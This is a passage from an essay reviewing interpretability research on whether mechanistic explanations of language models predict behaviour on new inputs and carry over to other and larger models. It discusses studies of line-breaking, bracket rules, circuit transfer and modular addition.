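Value probing, a method that needs less compute, trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the activations. If the classifier assigns similar probabilities to "first" and "second", the researchers predict that the model's answer is wrong.

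The measure of success was AUC-ROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

On familiar inputs, predicting behaviour often didn't require knowing the mechanism. For the multiple-choice questions, the simulation scored 0.785, while the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.810. For prices and Harry Potter, the simulation did worse than an ordinary probe, a classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the prompt's last token.

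The researchers then changed the inputs in ten ways, chosen because they lowered the model's accuracy. The table compares the simulation with the best method that did not use the mechanism.

| Change to the input | Model's accuracy | Simulation | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: lira signs instead of dollar signs | 96% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Prices: typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
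| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | >0.99 | 0.77 |
| Names: reworded question | 98% → 71% | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Cities: another language | 90% → 86% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Cities: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Multiple choice: "Alfa" and "Bravo" instead of A and B | 65% → 60% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Multiple choice: an extra, misleading option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
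| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The simulation did best on eight of the ten. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84%, which corresponds to a rise from about 0.72 for the best single rival to 0.86. The gain shrinks to about 0.06 if the simulation is compared with the best rival on each change, as in the table, although nobody could have known in advance which rival that would be.

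The competing methods were also inconsistent. The last-token probe scored 0.82 on ordinary sentences with two names, but 0.44, worse than guessing, when the researchers reworded the question. Value probing scored only 0.61 on the Chinese names, where the simulation was almost perfect, so reading the right variable's value isn't enough. The simulation also checks that the value still has its usual effect.

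The method is limited by the known mechanism. For the multiple-choice questions, that mechanism explains how the model picks a position in the list of options, but not how it works out the algebra or law in the question. This may be why the simulation gained so little on them.

A more basic limit is that both methods need activations from the model's run on the new input. They can check an answer while a system is in use, which would be valuable, but they can't forecast what the system will do in a situation before it arises. The changes tested were also mild, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign, and much smaller than the change a model would face if it were given control of a power grid.

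*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on a harder version of the problem. Entrants get an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a strong model has solved, and must predict whether the same model would solve systematically altered versions. On a sample of the data, a probe of one model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier that used signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Neither baseline uses a known mechanism. The organisers keep 30 unpublished problems on their own servers for the final test, so entrants cannot adjust their explanations to fit the answers.

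### A mechanism that predicted an illusion

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026; first published October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with lines of limited width. They made a prediction before running the model on a new input.

This is harder than it sounds, because the model receives tokens and cannot see the page. In the main example, the lines hold about 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break. If the next word were "tin", it would fit. The mechanism has four main steps:

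1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line contains so far. Each attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough count of tokens, which the head converts at about four characters each and corrects for unusually long or short ones. The heads' combined output gives a fairly accurate count.
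2. The model represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35–55 characters.
3. Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the count with the width of earlier lines. Their weights rotate one curve to line up with the other at a small offset, so that a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.
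4. Late in the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the likely next word. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

The researchers tested several of these steps separately. When they replaced the activations for a count of 42 with the average activations for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that the model would need others.

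The researchers then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to the characters "@@" instead. Diffs use "@@" as a delimiter, so it can be a sensible place to start counting. They reasoned that "@@" might also draw these heads away from the line break in ordinary prose, where it isn't a delimiter, and disrupt the count.

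When the researchers inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminium without changing the length of the lines, the heads did attend to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a break correctly. The effect also appeared when they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

To test whether any meaningless insertion would have done this, the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of those looked like code or delimiters. The sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to disrupt the prediction more, as the explanation implies.

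This is good evidence because the result was surprising. Someone who had only tested Haiku on prose would have had no reason to suspect "@@". The result resembles the "Mrs Potter" mistake that induction heads make, except that here the researchers constructed the new input themselves.

Still, the explanation did not predict the size of the effect, and Gurnee and colleagues found the other disruptive sequences by trying them. They also had to see the heads respond to "@@" in code before they could predict the effect in prose. Their account of how the heads count was detailed and largely correct, but a forecaster who had only that account and had never looked at git diffs would have missed the failure.

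The paper lists several things it did not study, including how the model handles documents whose line width varies and how it estimates the width from several earlier lines. Predicting the model's behaviour on such documents would need further work, even though this case is unusually well understood.

### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

The line-breaking prediction relied on components that the researchers believed caused the behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues asked in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025, revised 2026) whether a prediction needs to rely on causes at all.

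Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training labels equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from left to right. Valid training strings, such as "(())", satisfied both rules, and invalid ones, such as "(()))))", satisfied neither. All the models learned to classify such strings with at least 99% accuracy.

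The two rules gave different answers on the new strings. For example, "())(" has two brackets of each kind, so it is valid by the counting rule, but its first three brackets include more closing than opening ones, so it is invalid by the nesting rule. On 1,000 such strings, 66 of the 270 models followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and many others were in between.

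Li and colleagues tried to predict each model's rule from its attention patterns on familiar strings alone. At the end of a string, some heads attended more to every position that broke the nesting condition than to any other position, or less to every such position than to any other. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings, and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

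Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. About a third of the models that rejected more than half had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

A good forecast should also beat simpler ones. The researchers compared their forecast, which used attention patterns, with one based only on each model's training settings, such as its number of layers. They tested both on held-out models, using the same kind of score as Huang and colleagues. The attention forecast scored 0.85, lower than the settings forecast at 0.95. When every held-out model had a combination of settings that was absent from the other models, the settings forecast scored 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the attention forecast still scored 0.73. Looking inside the models was therefore useful mainly when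 the combination of settings was new, which is also when an assessor would most need help.

The result partly carried over to language. The researchers studied 79 larger transformers that turned statements into questions. In training examples like "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model could correctly move "does" to the front by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The two rules give different answers for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one produces the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences were more likely to follow the correct rule on new ones, and the forecast scored 0.76 on held-out models.

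However, 18 one-layer bracket models followed neither rule on the new strings. They judged each string by its first symbol alone, accepting it if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues think this behaviour is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unused mechanisms.

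The forecast correctly implied that these models would not follow the nesting rule, since none of them had a hierarchical head, but it did not predict what they would do instead. Li and colleagues discovered the first-symbol rule by running the models on the new strings, which nobody can do in the situations that matter most.

### When a predictive head works against its rule

Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. They made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes the hierarchical pattern but leaves the rest of the model in place.

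The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend to the positions that break the nesting condition. In models with these heads, the ablation weakened the nesting rule, as expected if the heads help apply it. Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the string's final position also breaks the condition, and otherwise attend to the rest. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation. So the presence of sign-matching heads was a sign that a model followed the rule, even though the heads made it follow the rule less closely. The results were similar when the researchers ablated one head at a time or used average attention patterns instead of even ones.

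This result depends on how the researchers classified the heads, which was by what they did on the new strings. When they classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as in the forecast, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment shows that a head can be associated with a rule and still work against it, but not that the heads used for the forecast generally do so. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

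The ablations reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. On new strings, the ablations often had large effects. Across models, the correlation between the effects on familiar and new strings was only 0.24.

Li and colleagues suggest that other components can compensate for the missing patterns on familiar strings but not on new ones. Backup heads in GPT-2 similarly compensate for the loss of other heads. If Li and colleagues are right, ablating a component on familiar data can't establish that it will be unimportant in an unfamiliar situation, so such tests aren't enough to show that part of a model is harmless.

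### One task, several circuits

Predictions about new inputs also assume that the model will handle them with the mechanism researchers have studied. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether this holds even within a single task. They used GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the wording, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they found a circuit and measured how faithfully it reproduced the model's behaviour on the others.

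One study compared 136 pairs of task variants, using a circuit found for each variant. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did. One task was to recall what a box contains after reading a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item, though most people would regard these as the same task.

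The results were better for completing repeated sequences, the task that induction heads perform. All nine pairs transferred in both directions, so some mechanisms have a wide scope.

A circuit could fail to transfer even if the model uses the same method for both variants, because each circuit in this comparison contained only the top 5% of the model's connections and may omit some that matter more for the other variant. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms, and that claim is easier to defend than a claim that all 93 pairs with some failure use different mechanisms.

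They also showed that a circuit with a high faithfulness score can be a mixture of separate circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. When they searched for one circuit on an equal mix of the two datasets, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the combined circuit might have thought that a single mechanism handled both tasks.

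Sorting examples by the connections that matter most for each one can separate such mixtures. This worked fairly well for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, but for the other pairs it did not consistently beat random sorting. Rai and colleagues leave open how to decide which group a new example belongs to, so someone could have an accurate explanation for each group and still not know which one to use for the next prompt.

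Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats these differences as a source of predictions. If a model uses similar circuits for different versions of a task, it may have learned a general method. Sun gives every connection $e$ in the network a score for each subtask $s$:

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{-e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here $M_{-e}$ is the model without that connection, $L$ measures performance on question $x$ with right answer $y$, and the average is over the subtask's questions. Two circuits are similar if they rank the connections in a similar order. A model's circuit stability is the average similarity between its circuits for different subtasks.

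Sun applied this to Google's Gemma 2 2B on additions of numbers with one to eight digits. A model that had learned that $a + b = b + a$ should use similar circuits for both orders. Gemma's circuits fell into different groups depending on whether the first or the second number was much longer. It got 70% of the answers right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the two-digit number came first.

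This association is interesting, but it doesn't yet predict behaviour on unseen problems. Sun had to find a circuit for each of the 64 combinations of lengths before comparing them, and the difference between circuits didn't indicate which order would be harder or by how much. The number of groups also depends on the similarity threshold for counting two circuits as the same. At 0.4, all 64 combinations form one group, and as the threshold approaches 1, each becomes its own group. Sun chose 0.6, but the threshold is worryingly close to a free parameter.

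Stable circuits are not always a good sign either. Sun also studied Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. Brackets make no difference to the value of an expression that contains only "not", but the model used different circuits with and without them, and adding brackets reduced its accuracy by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change its value, so the circuits should differ. They did, and the model's accuracy was much steadier. A researcher therefore has to know how the task should be solved before they can predict the model's behaviour from a difference in circuits.

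### How close are these findings to laws?

The table rates the four attempts at prediction against the conditions for a validated law. Rai and colleagues didn't propose a predictor, but their results are a reason for caution about how widely the others apply.

| Study | Stated scope | Known error | Parts tested separately | Predicted new cases | Argument that a new case is in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
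| Huang and colleagues | Five tasks in one model | Partly: scores for ten changes | Yes, for the key variables | Yes, but only after running the model | Partly: the task stays the same |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Line breaks in one model | No | Yes | Yes: one surprising failure | Partly: the heads respond to "@@" elsewhere |
| Li and colleagues | Two kinds of small model | Yes, for models like those studied | Yes, but some parts oppose the rule | Yes, on held-out models | Weak: accuracy falls with new training settings |
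| Sun | A few tasks in four models | No | No | No: each subtask needed its own circuit | No |

The second condition requires an error small compared with the margin that matters, and none of the studies quite provides one. AUC-ROC measures how well a method ranks answers in a test set where half the answers are wrong, so an assessor can't work out from it how many of the method's alarms would be false in a system that is nearly always right. The 96% figure from the bracket models is easier to use, but it depends on how common the nesting rule is among the models tested. The line-breaking study predicted the direction of an effect but not its size.

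### Does a prediction need the true cause?

Huang and colleagues tried to predict which of one model's answers were right, and got their best predictions from variables that cause those answers. Li and colleagues asked which of many models had learned a certain rule, and got useful predictions from heads that sometimes oppose the behaviour they predict. The results are compatible because the two studies asked different questions, but they suggest different views of what an explanation is for.

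Li and colleagues relate this to a dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists think that the terms of a successful theory, such as "quark" or "gravity", refer to things that exist. Instrumentalists think that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations, whether or not its terms refer to anything. Li and colleagues side with the instrumentalists. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a useful scientific model of the network, and don't insist that the network uses the heads where they found that structure to apply its rule.

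There is a good case for using correlations to predict behaviour, because an assessor wants to know what a system will do. Causal tests can mislead, since the effects of ablations on familiar strings correlated only weakly with their effects on new ones. Other sciences also use correlations. Li and colleagues mention research linking red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers, a link that can be useful without a full account of the biology.

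Causes matter more when someone wants to change a model. A developer who removed the sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule could strengthen it instead. Finding correlations also requires data on many models. Li and colleagues could find theirs because they had trained hundreds of small models and could run every one on the new strings. Nobody has hundreds of frontier models with a record of how each behaved when it had a real chance to escape supervision.

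Even an instrumentalist, who wants only reliable predictions, sometimes has to find out which explanation of a behaviour is true. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mentions male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. One of its neurons is active whenever a sentence mentions a doctor. The neuron might represent doctors or men, and sentences like those in the training data can't show which. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a sentence about a female doctor, so anyone predicting its translation has to find out which is right.

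Something can predict a behaviour without causing it, though. A barometer predicts storms, but holding its needle still does not prevent them. People can trust a barometer in a town where nobody has used one before because meteorologists know how air pressure is related to the weather. For the same reason, meteorologists know that carrying it up a mountain will lower the reading whatever the weather.

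Reliable prediction may be enough while researchers can keep checking it against new results. When they can't, they need a true reason to expect the connection to last, even if the predictor is only a symptom. Nobody has yet found such a reason for the sign-matching heads. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on new strings. The forecast should also work for models trained in other ways if learning the rule always produces these heads, but it may not if the connection is an accident of this training recipe.

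## Do mechanisms found in one model hold in other and larger models?

AI developers keep replacing their models, so a law that covered only one of them would soon be useless. To apply a finding to the next model, researchers need a reason to think it contains the same mechanism, and it isn't obvious what "the same" means. For example, head 5.5 in GPT-2 is an induction head. If OpenAI had trained GPT-2 again from different starting weights, the model would very likely still have had an induction head somewhere, but head 5.5 might well have done something else, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

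### What makes two circuits the same?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

- Function: the components do the same job, wherever they are.
- Timing: they develop at a similar point in training.
- Position: they sit at a similar depth, such as halfway through the layers.
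- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with the earlier heads that supply them with information.
- Place in weight space: their weights or activations have a similar geometric arrangement.

Trott considers only agreement in function strictly necessary. The other kinds of agreement make it more likely that a match is real, and they can also help researchers find a component in a new model, for example by looking in its usual position. Induction heads correspond across models in function, timing and relation, and roughly in position.

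Trott tested timing and position on something even simpler, heads that attend to the previous token. The developers of Pythia released versions that differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. Trott compared nine seeds of each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten English stories. A head's score was the average share of attention that each token gave to the one just before it:

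$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Here $A_h(i, j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve, fitted to the top score in every model at each stage of training, accounted for 95% of the variation. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and positions varied even more between model sizes. In larger models, the heads developed slightly earlier and faster, and the best ones gave more attention to the previous token.

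This is about the easiest case possible, as Trott acknowledges. The models share a design and training data, and the attention pattern is very simple. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the model's predictions. Even so, a monitor that relied on one particular head could read the wrong one if developers retrained the model with a different seed.

### One algorithm, changing heads

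Attention heads can also change function within a single training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including choosing between two names and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

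In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 helped to continue series such as "Thursday, Friday" until late in training, when head 11.0 took over this role. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes.

To find out whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained 160-million-parameter model chooses between names. For each step, they then measured what share of the influence came from the expected type of head, out of all the heads that could have affected that step. These shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. They were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

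The algorithm largely persisted, but the heads that carried it out changed. However, the 160-million-parameter model did not use the duplicate token heads that the others used. Heads that lower the score of repeated names also hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia. In Pythia, both names already had high scores by the time these heads acted, and the heads mostly lowered the score of the wrong name, which occurs twice. A component can therefore behave the same way in two models and have opposite effects on the answer.

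These results are encouraging, but the choice of models and tasks favoured agreement. All the models came from one family with the same training data, and the researchers chose tasks that small models can do. They warn that models may solve harder tasks with a greater variety of algorithms. A share of 50% also means that another mechanism could contribute substantially to the answer.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

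Networks can solve even a simple task in more than one way. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition that wraps around at 59, and found two main algorithms. In both, the network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers.

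The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points and reads the answer from the total. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between them, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

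$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on a 12-hour dial. Their midpoint is then the centre, which belongs to no slice. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

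Both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, but they respond differently when parts of their embeddings are removed. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the three main circles in each network's embeddings, a Clock network still got everything right, while a Pizza network fell to 91.4%. With only one circle kept, the Pizza network got 32.8%, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart. Someone who assumed it used the Clock algorithm would not have predicted those failures.

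Small design changes determined which algorithm a network learned. The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which an MLP block can easily compute. When attention weights were allowed to depart further from a fixed, uniform pattern, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed more of this flexibility before they switched, so making a network wider could be enough to change its algorithm.

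Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, and many used neither in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular representations.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, neurons with one spacing narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and neurons with other spacings reduce that set further. The theory predicts that the number of spacings grows only with the logarithm of the number at which addition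 wraps around, and experiments over a wide range of such numbers matched this prediction. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports this view by deriving the disc-shaped patterns in Pizza networks as a flattened version of a doughnut-shaped surface.

Both sides can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. The abstract algorithm predicts how many spacings a new network will need, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses Clock or Pizza. Anyone proposing a law that applies to many models therefore has to specify the level at which the models are alike, and that level may be too abstract for the prediction needed.

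### Three models, one task

There is a similar dispute about language models. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. Xu selected attention heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with the effect of removing random heads in the same layers. For the task of choosing between two names, the table shows the change in how often the right name was the model's top prediction.

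| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Removing previous-token heads did the most damage in Pythia, while the most damaging removals were S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Xu also tested three other tasks and reports that no two of the twelve task-model combinations had both the same main type of head and a similar effect. On this view, there is no single circuit behind a capability, and researchers have to work out the circuit again for each model.

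The models seem to share more than that, relying on many of the same types of head to different degrees. Removing the S-inhibition heads did almost equal damage in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE it hardly changed the top prediction, but it reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95, so these heads mattered in all three models. In another task, the model had to recall which of two people lived in which city. Removing previous-token heads did the most damage in both OLMo and OLMoE, and each lost about 41% of its accuracy.

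Tigges and colleagues found name movers important across the Pythia family, but in Xu's tests, removing them slightly improved Pythia's performance. The studies chose heads differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. When Xu removed name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia's logit for the right name went from 4.00 above the wrong name's to 0.47 below it, which is much closer to the earlier account.

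Xu studied one finished copy of each model, trained from a single random seed. OLMo and OLMoE share training data and differ mainly in OLMoE's use of experts, but Pythia differs from both in data and design. Three models are too few to tell whether data, design or chance produced the differences in Xu's results. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small fails the name task, preferring the right name only 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, so Xu's prompts or scoring were probably flawed in at least that part of the comparison.

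### Architecture against size

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, is more optimistic and claims that large models with the right kind of attention may be easier to study than researchers fear. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use to save memory, several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The six models ranged from 160 million to 7 billion parameters.

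Venkatesh counted how many attention heads had to be removed, in order of importance, to destroy 80% of a model's performance. The count depended far more on model family than on size. For choosing between names, it was one in every Qwen model and two to five in Pythia. For repeated random sequences, it was two to six in Qwen but 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. The difference was greatest for facts that all three models in a family knew, where the count was one in Qwen and 50 to 135 in Pythia.

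But the Pythia and Qwen families also differ in their training data, tokenisers and, for factual questions, prompt format. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Comparing the number of removals may also be unfair, because removing one shared set of keys and values disables six or seven Qwen heads at once. Six such removals in the largest Qwen model could disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 removed from the largest Pythia.

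In the Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the critical heads for names and facts were in layer 0, the first layer, so they may be essential to these tasks without having any special connection to them. Xu found that removing any five heads from the first layer of OLMo cut its accuracy at continuing series by 57.5 points on average, presumably because these heads do basic processing that everything else depends on. Venkatesh compared the critical Qwen heads with heads in other layers, which doesn't rule out the same explanation for them.

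Some of the results are hard to reconcile. For factual recall in the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight removals but a table gives one. Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, although Tigges and colleagues had found working induction heads in the same model.

Size had a clear effect within the Qwen family, where the type of attention stays the same. Removing all attention in layer 0 reduced factual accuracy by 36% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 97% in the model with 1.5 billion. The smaller model's most important head was in layer 4, so someone who had studied only that model would have looked in the wrong layer of the larger one.

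### Carrying a circuit from a small model to a large one

Perhaps researchers can learn how components in different models correspond, instead of expecting them to be in the same place. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, give every attention head and MLP block in a small model a score for its importance to a task. A learned matrix $W$ converts these scores, $s_S$, into predicted scores for the components of a larger model:

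$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W$$

To train $W$, they run the large model with the predicted circuit intact and the rest disrupted, and adjust $W$ until the output resembles the full model's. They then compare the predicted circuit with one found directly in the large model. The table below shows their results for multiple-choice questions. Each score is a circuit's faithfulness averaged over a range of sizes. The last column, calculated here from their rounded scores, gives the transferred circuit's gain over a random mapping as a share of the direct method's gain.

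| Small → large model | Random | Transferred | Direct | Transferred ÷ direct | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
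| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between similar Llama models and weakens on harder pairs. But the transferred scores for Llama barely change between the 3B and 8B models, while the direct score more than doubles. Transfer to the 3B model therefore looks perfect in large part because the direct method did poorly there. They suggest that direct methods become less reliable in larger models, but this doesn't explain why theirs did so much better on the 8B model.

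The small model's scores contain useful information. When the researchers shuffled them before applying $W$, the 3B model's transferred score on multiple-choice questions fell to 0.27, almost the random level. $W$ also worked on tasks left out of its training, which the researchers call zero-shot transfer.

Those tests used a new task, but the same large model that the method had learned $W$ from. Learning $W$ requires running and altering that model thousands of times, so the method can't predict the circuits of a model that hasn't been trained yet. It could still save work once the model exists.

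### Counting characters in open models

The line-breaking mechanism is a good test of transfer because Gurnee and colleagues described it in such detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for it in open models, using 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, the activations for successive character counts traced a helix, much like the curve in Haiku. A linear probe, fitted to the activations at each model's best layer, explained 79–87% of the variation in the count. In GPT-2 it explained only 36%, and the curve was much less regular.

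The best layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 18, whereas in Haiku the count was clearest in very early layers. As with Trott's heads, the mechanism's position in one model was a poor guide to its position in another.

Size alone didn't determine which models could do the task. The largest GPT-2 predicted only 20% of the line breaks correctly, against 64% for a much smaller Pythia model with 410 million parameters. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more, since some datasets contain more text with fixed line widths. Within the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 36% at 160 million parameters to 64% at 410 million. But the probe worked slightly better on the smaller model, so that model apparently represented the count but used it less. Finding a familiar representation in a new model therefore doesn't show that the model has the rest of the mechanism.

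A probe can't show that the model uses the count. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does. Removing the three dimensions that contain the helix made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. The researchers then trained the model to make its helix more regular, without correcting its line breaks. The average line-break error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

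This is impressive evidence that the helix matters, but the helix is only part of the explanation, even in a model where it clearly affects behaviour. When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the benefit came from other changes caused by the training.

The same geometry appears in only some kinds of counting. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They found similar curves when a model could work out the quantity from the tokens immediately involved, but more complicated or incoherent representations when it had to combine information from different positions or extract meaning. Attention heads also transformed the curves differently in the two model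 families.

### How a mechanism can change with scale

A larger model may solve a task with a mechanism that smaller ones lack. One-layer transformers have no induction heads, for example, so no study of them could have revealed how induction heads work. A sudden improvement in performance can be a sign that a new mechanism has formed. If the new mechanism gives the same answers as the old one, researchers have to look inside the model to detect it. The old circuit, run alone, will reproduce less of the model's behaviour. Researchers may miss the new mechanism if it is active only in situations they haven't tried.

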